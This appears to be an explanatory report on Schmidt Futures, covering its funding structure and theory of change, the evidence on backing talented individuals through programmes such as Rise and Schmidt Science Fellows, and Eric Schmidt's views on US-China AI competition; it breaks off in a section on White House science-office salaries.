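# Schmidt Futures' theory of change: talent, science and national competitiveness

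## What was Schmidt Futures, and how did it expect its money to matter?

Schmidt Futures is a philanthropic venture that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2017 to find exceptional people, back them early and connect them with one another. In its first seven years it paid for fellowships for teenagers and young scientists, climate models and broadband planning in American states. From 2022 it also funded AI2050, a fellowship programme for researchers working on problems that society must solve to benefit from artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 the couple moved the venture's core science work into a new charity, Schmidt Sciences, and Schmidt Futures kept its name but had a much smaller remit.

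Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and its executive chairman until 2018. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US government commission that reported in 2021. That year he also launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that continues the commission's work on American competitiveness, and became its chairman. Since 31 October 2026 he has also chaired the board of trustees of the California Institute of Technology, according to Caltech's *Dr. Eric Schmidt Elected as Chair of the Board of Trustees* (2026).

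A theory of change is a funder's account of the steps by which it expects its money to produce the results it wants. Claus, Davel and colleagues (2023), in *How to build Theories of Change for transdisciplinary research*, define it more strictly, as "a set of testable hypotheses". The stricter definition is useful because each hypothesis can fail separately. For example, someone who endows scholarships for poor students assumes that lack of money keeps them out of university. If they stay away for some other reason, the scholarships will change little.

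### A company that could invest as well as give

A limited liability company named Futures Action Network operated Schmidt Futures, which was not a separate legal entity, using money from several Schmidt sources, including a private foundation called the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. These details come from *Risk Capital in Action*, a 2022 profile of the couple's giving in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy. The owner of such a company can donate to charities, invest in start-ups and give to political causes, and the company is not subject to the transparency laws that bind non-profits. Other technology billionaires, including Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, have also chosen this structure. In *Venture Philanthropy*, a 2020 interview in Leaders magazine, Wendy Schmidt described Schmidt Futures as "a facility for public benefit, rather than a conventional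 charity".

As a result, nobody outside Schmidt Futures can add up everything it spent. The Fund for Strategic Innovation has to file accounts, which give a partial view. In 2019 the couple put $107 million of securities into the Fund, and the Fund gave out $59.4 million. About half of that, $30 million, went to the Rhodes Trust, the Oxford body that runs the Rhodes Scholarships and was a partner of Schmidt Futures in two fellowship programmes. In 2021 the couple paid in $358.5 million, 94% of what they put into all their giving vehicles that year. Money can stay in a foundation for years, so the 2021 figure reflects what they intended to give more than what the Fund gave out.

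In November 2019 Eric and Wendy Schmidt announced a $1 billion commitment to find and support talent across all their philanthropic initiatives, including those for oceans and clean energy. It is the best-known figure attached to Schmidt Futures, and readers often mistake it for the organisation's budget. Schmidt Ocean Institute's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Announce New $1 Billion Philanthropic Commitment* put the couple's giving over the previous 13 years at a little more than $1 billion. The anchor of the new commitment was Rise, a programme for 15- to 17-year-olds that Schmidt Futures and the Rhodes Trust run together. In March 2022 *Risk Capital in Action* could not establish how much of the commitment the couple had spent, but judged that only a fraction had gone out, at least publicly.

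### The reasoning, step by step

Schmidt Futures does not seem to have published a theory of change under that name, but it did have a one-line strategy. In a presentation at the US National Academies, Stuart Feldman, then its chief scientist, described "a risk transfer strategy to create public value from private philanthropy" (Feldman, 2020, *Schmidt Futures*). AVPN, a network of social investors, uses almost the same phrase in its entry on Schmidt Futures, and adds that the bets are on talent and that government or business can follow them. In other words, the philanthropist accepts the losses on unproven people, and institutions with far more money but less freedom to fail provide funding once a bet has paid off.

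That line doesn't explain why the bets should succeed. The fuller argument below is a reconstruction, based mostly on Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022) and *Genius doesn’t happen on its own* (2021), a Fortune essay by Eric Braverman, the founding chief executive.

1. Existing institutions miss many exceptional people.
2. Early support changes what those people go on to achieve.
3. Networks multiply what each of them can do.
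4. Successful examples draw in larger money, including government's.

Schmidt Futures told its partners that "the market for talent is broken", meaning that it fails to match able people with money, mentors and jobs. Braverman wrote that for every Marie Curie or Albert Einstein there are ten more "true originals" who never get an opportunity, because someone thought them too young, too inexperienced, too far away or too different. He gave no source for the ratio, but he did cite the response to Rise, which drew 50,000 applicants for 100 places in its first year. That is good evidence that many teenagers want such a prize, but weaker evidence that schools and universities had overlooked them, since ambitious pupils with attentive teachers also enter competitions.

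Based on this picture of the market, he wanted every scholarship and award for young people to be searchable in one place, and he wanted selectors to look beyond exam results to perseverance, empathy and a sense of calling. Rise therefore required each applicant to complete a service challenge by doing something to help other people.

Braverman used biographical examples to argue for early support. Curie's father brought laboratory equipment home, and a teacher, Helen Chesnutt, encouraged the young Langston Hughes. People become great, he wrote, "because someone sees them early and stands with them". He added that research finds that childhood and adolescent experiences, not only test scores, significantly predict how lives turn out. But funders can't necessarily change those experiences by spending money, and a list of famous people who had mentors leaves out the people who had mentors but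 never became famous.

Eric Schmidt drew his version of the argument from business. In the journalist Catherine Cheney's interview with him and his wife, *Eric and Wendy Schmidt commit $1B to support young talent* (2019), he said that people and teams, rather than ideas, had driven his whole career. The couple gather people first, hear what they propose and then back whatever seems best. For most research grants, a panel judges a proposed project. Schmidt Futures was willing to choose the person first, and Feldman's slides specify "exceptional talent with limited track records". This approach depends heavily on selection, and a funder that is good at spotting talent will pick people who would have succeeded anyway. Its list of alumni will look the same as that of a funder whose support made the difference.

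The case for networks was partly practical. According to the fact sheet, brilliant people waste effort if they work alone and build every tool from scratch. So Schmidt Futures set up "virtual institutes", in which researchers at several universities work on one problem and share engineers, data or equipment. One institute worked on making climate models more accurate. Another, with a five-year commitment of $40 million, started by placing professional software engineers at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington, so that a climate scientist who programs poorly, for example, could work with someone who programs well.

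Braverman claimed much more than that. He described networks of talented people as a standing system that keeps solving problems without waiting for any one person to act, and his evidence was that Rise finalists had begun helping each other during the selection. Wendy Schmidt's model was Silicon Valley, where she had watched networked computers transform one industry after another, and she described the family's own organisations as a distributed network too. Neither account includes a way to tell whether a network multiplies its members' work or is only a social group. Braverman partly acknowledged this when he called for "more rigorous research about how exceptional talent working together can improve society". By April 2022, some years after it had begun spending money on its ideas about talent, Schmidt Futures was planning a Science of Talent Initiative to gather evidence on them by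 studying how to select and develop gifted people.

The last step matters most, because even the Schmidts' fortune is small compared with a government's budget. Schmidt Futures expected to move others "through the power of example". Wendy Schmidt said that governments tend to follow rather than lead, so philanthropists should go first and open doors.

One case in the 2022 fact sheet fits this almost exactly. Schmidt Futures had funded a competition in four states for ideas that would raise the net income of 10,000 local families by 10% within three years. One Arizona entry, Ask Benji, was a chatbot that nudged high-school seniors to apply for federal student aid. It reached more than 30,000 students during the grant. Arizona's schools superintendent then awarded the team $1.5 million of public money over two years to extend it to all of the state's roughly 70,000 seniors. It is less certain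 whether the chatbot worked. Of the students who received its messages, 60% completed the aid form, 14 percentage points above the state average, but those students may already have differed from others in the state before they got any messages.

A larger case in the same document relied on advising officials directly, rather than running a pilot and waiting for them to notice. Eric Schmidt chaired the Reimagine New York Commission, and Schmidt Futures supported its work. The commission issued 21 recommendations in early 2021, and Schmidt Futures credited them with a state law on affordable broadband. New York also has a $1 billion programme to extend broadband access. "Example" understates how Schmidt Futures hoped to move public money, which included advice and access as well as demonstration.

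All four steps concern people and leave open what those people will work on. Schmidt Futures described its target only as "hard problems in science and society" and left much of the choice to the people it selected, whereas a foundation set up to eliminate malaria can hire, fund and lobby with that one disease in mind. Schmidt Futures expected machine learning to drive a golden age of scientific discovery, but worried that recent technological advances had excluded too many people, "reducing competitiveness and shrinking the middle class". National competitiveness was therefore one of several concerns in its own statement of aims.

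Individual programmes had tighter arguments. Feldman's slides give a "thesis" for each part of the science portfolio. One is that universities must change to make use of modern software and AI. Another is that much creativity goes unused because truly new work is risky to attempt. These theses are closer to testable hypotheses than anything in the general pitch.

### What became of it

Wendy Schmidt told Leaders that a philanthropist must wait ten years to know whether the work has had any impact. Schmidt Futures changed shape before ten years had passed. Braverman, who built the organisation after running the Clinton Foundation and then the Schmidts' family office, left in August 2023 to start his own charity, Telescope. Axios' *First look* reported that the Schmidts planned to give Telescope seed funding, and that Feldman and Elizabeth Young McNally, who ran the talent programmes, would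 become joint chief executives of Schmidt Futures.

Schmidt Sciences followed in 2024, with Feldman as president. In their launch statement on its website, the Schmidts described it as having "evolved from the core science work" of Schmidt Futures. AI2050 moved to the new organization.

Then in May 2024 Tom Kalil, the chief innovation officer and a former science official in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, launched Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps wealthy donors design and run science programmes. The Schmidts made the founding donation, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024). Kalil would not tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy how large it was (*How Philanthropy Can Fund a Tech Revolution*, 2024). Like Schmidt Futures, the new organisation aims to draw in larger sums, but from other rich families,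 who give an average of about 1.2% of their assets a year by the estimate Kalil cites.

It is hard to establish what still runs under the Schmidt Futures name in late 2026. In May 2024, Schmidt Futures' *Frequently asked questions* described its work as projects on "specific, finite problems" connected to other Schmidt efforts, and named no programmes. By then a different company, Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC, was operating it on a charitable basis as a subsidiary of the Fund for Strategic Innovation. Non-charitable capital had funded some of its activities, but only "historic" ones. That description is two and a half years old, but it suggests that if the name still covers anything active, it is a small project funder inside the Fund.

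The fellowships did not depend on the Schmidt Futures name. Kindora, a database of grant-makers, lists two awards from the Fund to the Rhodes Trust: $7.04 million for 105 people in the Schmidt Science Fellows programme and $5.94 million for 305 people in Rise. It gives no clear date for either award.

Several organisations share the Schmidts' name or money, and news reports often run them together.

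| Body | Founded | Form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Family Foundation | 2006 | Charitable foundation | Clean energy, food systems, human rights and marine technology |
| Schmidt Ocean Institute | 2009 | Non-profit | Ocean research, with a ship that scientists use free of charge |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation | 2014 | Private foundation | Money for other Schmidt programmes, including Schmidt Futures |
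| Schmidt Futures | 2017 | Initiative operated by a limited liability company | Finding talented people and connecting them to work on public problems |
| SCSP | 2021 | Non-profit | Policy work on US competitiveness in AI and other technologies |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2024 | Non-profit | Research in AI and computing, astrophysics, biosciences and climate, and programmes that cross fields |

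## Why fund individuals, and does it speed up science?

The Schmidts' case for funding people begins with talent that existing institutions miss. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school pupils from many countries attempt the same problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) found that people who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of advancing research later. But entrants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented entrants from rich countries.

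So talent does go to waste, but a better search would not have helped these teenagers, because national selectors had already found all of them. They presumably fell behind afterwards, for example because they couldn't afford a good university or had to earn a living. This is a stronger argument for supporting known talent than for searching for unknown talent.

### How Rise chose teenagers

Applying to Rise was free but required a smartphone, some English and persistence through months of assessment. In the second year, the assessment included group interviews, reviews of each applicant's service project by peers and experts, and formal talent tests, according to MIT News' *Two first-year students named Rise Global Winners*. Winners in the first year were to get lifelong help with university costs, careers and public-benefit projects, plus a three-week summit every year (The Chronicle of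 Philanthropy, *100 Teens Get Lifetime Support to Foster Global Service Work*, 2021).

In its first year Rise took 1 applicant in 500, and it is very hard to choose accurately at that rate. Suppose that 500 of the 50,000 applicants were exceptional, and that an assessment passed 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would pass 450 exceptional applicants and 2,475 others, so only about 15% of those who passed would be exceptional. A second, equally accurate assessment would raise that share to about 77%, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. This is a good reason to spend months and use several methods. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since a confident teenager who speaks good English will do well with interviewers, peers and experts. Even a perfect process would have turned away 400 of the 500 exceptional applicants, because there were only 100 places.

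A service challenge can show whether applicants finish what they start, which an exam can't, but not who would have done well without the prize. One of the first winners, Christian Maboko, lived in a refugee camp in Kenya where 1% of high-school graduates go to college, and Rise's money could plausibly change his life. Two of the second year's winners were already first-year students at MIT when the university reported their awards, so at least one other institution had recognized their talent.

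Any assessment at 16 will also miss people who develop late. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, chess and sport. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten were nearly 90% different people, and the figure was about the same for top school pupils and top university students. Early success is still informative, because athletes who reach international junior championships are 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach senior ones. But so few athletes reach the junior championships that more than 70% of senior internationals never competed in them. If the same holds for Rise, each winner is a reasonable bet, but choosing outstanding teenagers is a poor way to find most future top performers. The comparison is loose,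 because Rise also looked for empathy and perseverance.

Eric Schmidt told reporters in 2021 that it was "still a question" whether anyone can identify exceptional people at 16. He believed it was possible and pointed to the first winners as an illustration, but winners who have just been chosen are not evidence that the selection process works. In McKinsey Quarterly's *In disruptive times, the power comes from people*, he described exceptional people as "just born different". If he is right, finding them matters more than anything a funder does for them afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that early support changes what people achieve.

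Rise has stopped seeking new winners, and its website says there are "no plans for additional cycles". Rise (2024) counted 400 winners and 1,600 finalists when it announced its fourth cohort, and it has listed no cohort since. The benefits are also narrower than those the first winners heard about. Rise now says they "may include" one summit, a need-based four-year scholarship and the chance to compete for project money.

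Rise could still run a proper test by comparing winners with finalists who scored almost as well and seeing whether their lives diverged. Finalists received some training and could also compete for money, so the comparison would measure only the effect of the extra support winners received.

### Schmidt Science Fellows and the cost of changing fields

Schmidt Science Fellows, founded in 2018, chooses people about ten years older than Rise does, and it relies on the kind of institution that Rise tried to bypass. Universities nominate their own doctoral students, and the programme picks those universities partly for how good their doctoral training is. Twenty-five institutions nominated the 32 fellows of 2026, who brought the total to 241, according to Schmidt Science Fellows. Each fellow receives $110,000 a year for up to two years, UCSF reports, so stipends for a cohort of that size could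 cost about $7 million. Selectors have far more evidence than Rise did, including candidates' research and their supervisors' opinions. Other funders have this evidence too, which makes it more likely that a fellow would have found money elsewhere without the programme.

The programme differs from others in requiring fellows to leave the field of their doctorate. Hannah Richards, a 2026 fellow, is moving from analytical chemistry to marine biology to develop treatments for a fungal infection that kills leatherback turtle eggs. Schmidt Science Fellows' *Guidance for Nominating Partners* requires that the move make possible a scientific goal the fellow could not reach by carrying on as before, and the new field can't be a social science.

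On average, scientists' work has less impact after such moves. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far new work departs from a researcher's earlier work and found that its impact falls steeply with distance. They used 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia, and the pattern held across fields and career stages. A reviewer of the working paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), thought it didn't explore the benefits of pivoting enough and raised the timing of rewards as another possible explanation.

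*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) found that changing fields can set people back even early on, when they have less expertise to lose. The study covered 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one American university. Applicants who moved an average distance from their previous field were 5.3% less likely to get in than similar applicants who stayed in theirs (0.8 percentage points, against an admission rate of 15%). Those who enrolled after changing fields graduated more slowly, with a 10.7% lower chance of finishing at any given time. They published about as much as other students, drew about as many citations and were no more likely to have an exceptional success, so there was little sign that changing fields was a high-risk, high-reward bet. Schmidt's fellows are hand-picked and have already finished a doctorate, so their odds may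 be better.

The review by Güllich and colleagues, by contrast, found that Nobel laureates had worked across more disciplines and pursuits than winners of national science awards, and had progressed more slowly early on. But comparing only people who reached the top can mislead, because anyone who started slowly or spread their early efforts widely needed some other strength to get there.

A scientist who moves to another discipline may help the new field more than the move helps the scientist. If so, too few scientists will move, and a philanthropist has a decent reason to pay them to. That would justify the fellowship even if the fellows' own citation counts were disappointing, but it would also make success difficult to measure. Contacts may matter as much as the stipend. Xiang and colleagues estimated, imprecisely, that a recommender from the new field removes roughly three quarters of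 the admissions penalty. This is one of the few pieces of outside evidence for the Schmidts' belief in networks, but it concerns individual recommendations, whereas Schmidt Science Fellows also spends money on three week-long gatherings.

### Do people-based grants produce better research?

The strongest evidence for funding individuals comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds people rather than projects and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH grants had short review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and little forgiveness at renewal. To make the comparison fair, the economists gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the Howard Hughes group, and looked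 at how each group's work changed over time. They found that the Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of inquiry.

This evidence fits some of the Schmidts' programmes better than others. Schmidt Polymaths is close to the Howard Hughes model, giving early- and mid-career scientists up to $2.5 million over five years to try new disciplines or methods (Schmidt Sciences, *Eight Scientists named 2025 Schmidt Polymaths to tackle breakthroughs in new disciplines*, 2025). Rise chose people with almost no record, and a postdoctoral fellowship lasts a year or two, so neither resembles patient support for an accomplished scientist. The study also can't separate the benefit of choosing a person from the benefit of leaving that person alone for years, since Howard Hughes did both.

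Comparing applicants who narrowly won or lost funding is a more useful way to judge early bets. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) did this for one funding competition and found that the narrow winners went on to accumulate more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the gap to winners having more resources to apply for further grants and to losers no longer competing. An early award can therefore change a career a great deal, but science doesn't necessarily gain, because the two groups were about equally promising and much of the later money might have gone to either. Funders should be careful about taking credit for the quality of alumni who keep winning grants.

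In American medical research, narrowly missing a grant seems to have done less harm. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed young scientists who had narrowly won or missed an NIH grant. Those who missed each received $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years, but the gap closed over the following five, and their later work outperformed that of the narrow winners. This may be partly because the weaker losers left science. Together with the finding that losers stop competing, the study suggests that early money does the most good when it reaches people who would otherwise give up, who aren't necessarily those with the most impressive applications.

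Nobody seems to have published an outside evaluation of Rise, Schmidt Science Fellows or the Schmidts' AI fellowships. In Schmidt Sciences' first impact report, for 2025, Eric and Wendy Schmidt introduce "some of the stories" of the people and organisations they support. Stories of successful grantees can't show how similar people did without the money, which is what the Howard Hughes study examined.

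### Removing bottlenecks

The Schmidts also expect better tools to speed up science. In a 2023 essay for MIT Technology Review, quoted in Semafor's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt to launch AI science moonshot*, Eric Schmidt wrote that AI would make science "much more exciting — and in some ways unrecognizable". The underlying argument is that a field moves only as fast as its slowest step, so removing that step helps everyone in the field.

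When testing chemicals one at a time slows research, a model can predict which few are worth testing. A laboratory tests them, and the results improve the next prediction. Feldman called this using AI to drive the "outer loop" of research, and by January 2020 Schmidt Futures had six projects under way that used this approach, including work on antibiotics and catalysts. The approach speeds up research only if it addresses the right bottleneck. If clinical trials are what delay new drugs, finding candidates faster won't make the drugs available sooner.

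Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a task that had previously required slow experiments. In *Braver, Newer Science* (2025), a slide presentation for Schmidt Sciences, former Schmidt Science Fellow Suhas Mahesh asked how to create "the AlphaFold moment" for weather, materials, drug discovery and other subjects. He also listed several obstacles. AlphaFold learned from a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and Mahesh estimated that something comparable would need about 100,000 experiments. For some systems, such as the surfaces of catalysts, nobody can collect good data. Other problems span many scales of length and time or lack a settled theory, and some are hard to state as a single prediction task.

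Fellowships alone can't remove most of these obstacles, so Schmidt Futures and its successor have also paid for teams and shared equipment, partly through the virtual institutes. The institute for climate models was still choosing among 19 proposals in January 2020. By June 2026, its researchers had produced a paper predicting that thawing permafrost will cause a net release of carbon dioxide earlier in this century. Schmidt Sciences' *Scientific Outputs* lists the paper among its results. The paper shows that the institute produces research, but not how much of it the same people would have done anyway. Schmidt Sciences has since used the virtual institute model for industrial feedstocks and the humanities.

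A focused research organisation is a non-profit team, run like a start-up, that has a few years and a fixed budget to build one tool or data set. The work is too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. Schmidt Futures backed Convergent Research, which sets up such organisations. One of them, E11 Bio, is developing cheaper ways to map the connections in a brain. Eric Schmidt has also funded Future House, a non-profit that set out to build an "AI scientist" able to sift through thousands of papers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023).

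The largest of these efforts again funds individuals. The Schmidts committed $148 million to AI in Science postdoctoral fellowships, according to an essay in Time. UC San Diego describes this sum as part of $400 million in efforts to support people who develop or use AI. The fellowships now reach about 160 postdocs and 20 faculty members a year at nine universities. Schmidt Sciences' *AI in Science* justifies them on the grounds that scientists are adopting AI slowly and unevenly, and that wider use would help them ask new questions.

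Wider use of AI may narrow research towards established fields. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a 2026 study in Nature, by James Evans and colleagues, of 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published over three times as many papers as those who didn't and advanced faster in their careers, but the tools favoured well-established fields over new ones. Energetic scientists may adopt new tools sooner, which would explain part of the gap in output. The narrowing is a bigger worry for the Schmidts, since they want AI to open up new questions. A fellowship could push against it by choosing people who work where data are scarce.

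### What can a philanthropy add when companies have the best models?

In 2026, many of the largest AI results in mathematics came from companies' unreleased models, which academics can't buy access to even with a fellowship. In November 2025, Mahesh asked whether academic AI research was at risk of becoming irrelevant, and how philanthropists should rethink what they fund now that so much private capital has arrived.

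Mathematics is probably the field where a philanthropist can help least, because a proof needs no laboratory and a company with a strong model and enough computing can do nearly everything itself. In chemistry or ecology, somebody still has to take measurements. Several of the opportunities Mahesh identified are similarly practical: archives like the Protein Data Bank for other fields, independent reports on where AI tools fail, and software good enough to draw graduate students away from lab work. He also wanted to stop private companies from taking control of the tools that scientists come to depend on. Eric Schmidt has called for shared scientific platforms that extend beyond any single university or company, according to UChicago News.

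Data on that scale are expensive, however. The entire $148 million for AI in Science would cover 100,000 experiments at $1,480 each, and working out one protein structure usually costs far more. Governments paid for most of the Protein Data Bank, and they would probably have to pay for the next dataset like it.

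## How does this philanthropy relate to competition with China?

Eric Schmidt wants the US government to pay for much more research, and the main reason he gives is China. He made the case at length in an essay for the journal Daedalus, *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), which draws on the work of the NSCAI. Put as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI will decide much of a country's economic and military strength.
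2. A few digital platforms tend to dominate the world market, and the country that hosts them can spread its own values and rules.
3. China has the resources and the government backing to overtake the United States within a decade.
4. American companies can't hold off a rival of that size alone.
5. The US government must therefore fund research, attract talented people and work more closely with industry.

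The premise about platforms depends on network effects. Each new user makes a platform more useful to the others, so people gather on a few services, and many countries come to rely on services that foreigners design and host. If China hosted them, Schmidt argued, its government could collect users' data and "extend aspects of its domestic system of control". It could also threaten to withdraw a service in a crisis, though he called this threat hypothetical.

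For talent, Schmidt used the Global AI Index, which ranks countries on 143 indicators. The United States scored five times higher than China on talent, its widest lead in any category, and India came second. This part of his argument is the closest to his philanthropy, because both treat able people as the scarce resource. But the two don't fit together perfectly, because Rise looked for teenagers all over the world, and a gifted Kenyan adds to American strength only by moving to the United States or working with Americans.

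Schmidt proposed separating the US and Chinese technology industries where security was at stake, while continuing trade and joint research elsewhere. He wrote that the United States should stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips and should talk to China and Russia about limits on military AI.

Congress did not mention China when it set up the NSCAI, but the commission's final report named the country more than 600 times, according to *The Bridge Builder*, Northrop's (2022) profile of Schmidt for The Wire China. The commissioners warned that China "possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to lead the world in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They asked for $32 billion a year in federal funding for non-defence AI research, another $8 billion a year for defence research, and easier immigration for scientists and engineers. By June 2022, Northrop reported, 54 pieces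 of legislation written by the commission had become law, many presumably as provisions of larger bills. Few advisory bodies can match that number. It doesn't show how much money followed, though, since a provision may commit billions or merely order a study.

### How his view changed

When hackers attacked Google in 2009, Schmidt argued for staying in China because he thought the company could help the country become more open. He lost that argument, and Google moved its operations to Hong Kong. Northrop dates Schmidt's change of mind to between 2018 and 2021, when he chaired the commission. In 2022 he told her that the battle with China over platforms would be "the defining event of the rest of our lives".

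By December 2025, Schmidt was describing several races. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an essay for Time, Schmidt (2025) wrote that American laboratories were trying to build the most powerful systems while China was trying to spread AI through its whole economy. He cited a poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37% of American workers. Weekly use doesn't show that workers produce more, but the gap illustrates his worry that the United States could have the best models and still gain less from AI than China. He called for more electricity for data centres, training for workers and a new American lead in open models, which anyone can download and run.

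In May 2026 Schmidt spoke at SCSP's annual exhibition in Washington. According to a transcript of the talk, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), he had thought a year earlier that China was one to two years behind, but recent analysis put the gap within six months. He had pressed both the Trump and Biden administrations to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He thought the restrictions had worked but were losing their effect because Chinese engineers had learned to build nearly equal models on slower chips. He was glad to see a real competitor but disliked China's practice of releasing its models openly, because hardly anyone can control them once they are released.

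That complaint is hard to reconcile with his earlier essays. In 2022 he feared that China would have too much control over the services other countries used. But a government that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own computers, where China can't switch it off or see what users type. The model's training may still affect its answers on political subjects. A terrorist could also modify the open American models he asked for in Time as easily as Chinese ones.

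On 22 October 2026, at a business summit in San Francisco, Schmidt again put the gap between American and Chinese AI at about six months and predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. He also said that China was not America's enemy and that the competition was not zero-sum, according to the state newspaper China Daily (中国日报, *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型*, 2026). The Chinese government has an obvious interest in those last remarks, so their exact wording deserves some caution. But they would be consistent with his earlier positions. He proposed talks in 2022, and in July 2025 he urged countries to agree on boundaries for AI (Tang, *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules*, 2025). His views have changed more on how far ahead the United States is and what it would have to do to win.

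### Is the American lead shrinking?

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Stanford who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, disagreed with the commission from the start. He told Northrop in 2022 that the United States had "an enduring lead" and that there was an incentive to exaggerate what China could do. He also doubted that AI would make a huge difference to national security or the economy within ten years.

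The American lead in AI has lasted but now seems to be a matter of months. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Schmidt gave the same figure that month, though their agreement is weaker evidence if both men relied on the same analyses. The gap could also be larger or smaller, because companies in either country may have stronger unreleased models.

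China is weaker in hardware. The slower chips that Schmidt described in May probably make it more expensive to run models for large numbers of people. Export restrictions may therefore still limit how much AI China can run, even if they no longer keep its best models far behind. This may be one reason for Chinese companies to give models away, since users who download a model run it on their own computers.

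On this evidence, Ding has so far been right that the United States would stay ahead, and Schmidt is probably right that the lead is thin. Ding's doubts about the importance of AI look weaker now. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier, according to *Eric Schmidt's path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The commission's forecast is hard to test because its decade runs until 2031, and if the United States still leads then, the commissioners can say that this is because the country took their advice.

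China may already be ahead in open models. In his Time essay, Schmidt urged the United States to "reclaim open-source leadership", which implies that the country had lost it. So there is more than one answer to who is winning. This gives some support to an objection that Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, made in 2022. "In a race, two people are running to the same thing," he told Northrop, arguing that it makes no sense to condemn China's use of AI and also claim to be racing it.

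Ylli Bajraktari, who was the commission's executive director and now runs SCSP, replied that the competition is ultimately about values, and that two of the report's 16 chapters dealt with responsible and ethical use. His reply answers the charge that the commission neglected ethics, but it concedes much of Sherman's argument. If the goal is AI that respects democratic values, the United States could lead on every benchmark and still fail. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress because of both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. "Race" fits better where either country could use the same capability against the other, as with cyberattacks. A few months might matter a great deal there.

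### What the Schmidts' money has paid for

Most of the Schmidts' spending on competition with China has gone through bodies other than Schmidt Futures. The largest is SCSP, and about a dozen of the commission's staff joined it when the commission closed. Schmidt took the idea for SCSP from a project that Henry Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller set up in the 1950s in response to the Cold War. SCSP is a subsidiary of the Fund for Strategic Innovation, which also paid for Schmidt Futures, and Schmidt is SCSP's main funder, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025). Despite this shared funding, SCSP and Schmidt Futures had different roles.

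SCSP tries to exert influence through its exhibition, which is free to attend and drew thousands of officials, soldiers, executives and students in 2025. Lockheed Martin staged demonstrations, OpenAI promoted its work with a government laboratory, and the governor of Mississippi came looking for investment in data centres. Bajraktari told Goldman that SCSP aimed to bring companies, universities and government together in a city that makes technology policy but isn't a technology centre. Protesters outside chanted "No tech for genocide" during Schmidt's speech.

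In the summer of 2020, Schmidt himself also gathered experts into the China Strategy Group to write a technology policy for the next administration. Two of its members, Elizabeth Economy and Jason Matheny, later joined the Biden administration. The group proposed a reserve corps of outside specialists with security clearances, whom the government could call on at short notice. The proposed corps resembles the Schmidts' idea of a talent network, with the network serving the government.

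In 2021, the couple gave Yale $15.3 million to set up the Schmidt Program on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technologies, and National Power, which brings technical and policy researchers together. This part of their giving closely follows his argument, as the program's title shows.

Schmidt Futures' own clearest contribution was the Quad Fellowship, which the governments of the United States, India, Japan and Australia announced in 2021. It was meant to send 100 students a year from those four countries to American universities for graduate study in science and technology. Schmidt Futures ran it at first, and the Institute of International Education later took over. The fellowship closely follows the Daedalus essay, since it brings talent from India and two American allies to the United States. A hundred students a year can build friendships between future scientists and officials, but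 they are far too few to change the balance of talent between countries.

All the Schmidts' grants have the same problem of scale. AI2050 was to spend an average of $25 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $32 billion a year that the commission wanted from the government. If the commission's advice influenced even 1% of that sum, that would be $320 million a year, nearly 13 times as much as AI2050. Drawing in government money, the last of the four steps in the Schmidts' reasoning, therefore matters far more to national competitiveness than anything they could buy themselves. It also gives a private donor influence over public spending, which voters and ethics lawyers have good reason to scrutinize.

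### Salaries at the White House science office

The most serious dispute over Schmidt Futures concerned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits while an outside body keeps paying them. Schmidt Futures reportedly couldn't fund such posts directly because a limited liability company ran it. Schmidt Futures instead gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit whose Day One Project placed fellows in government and paid them.

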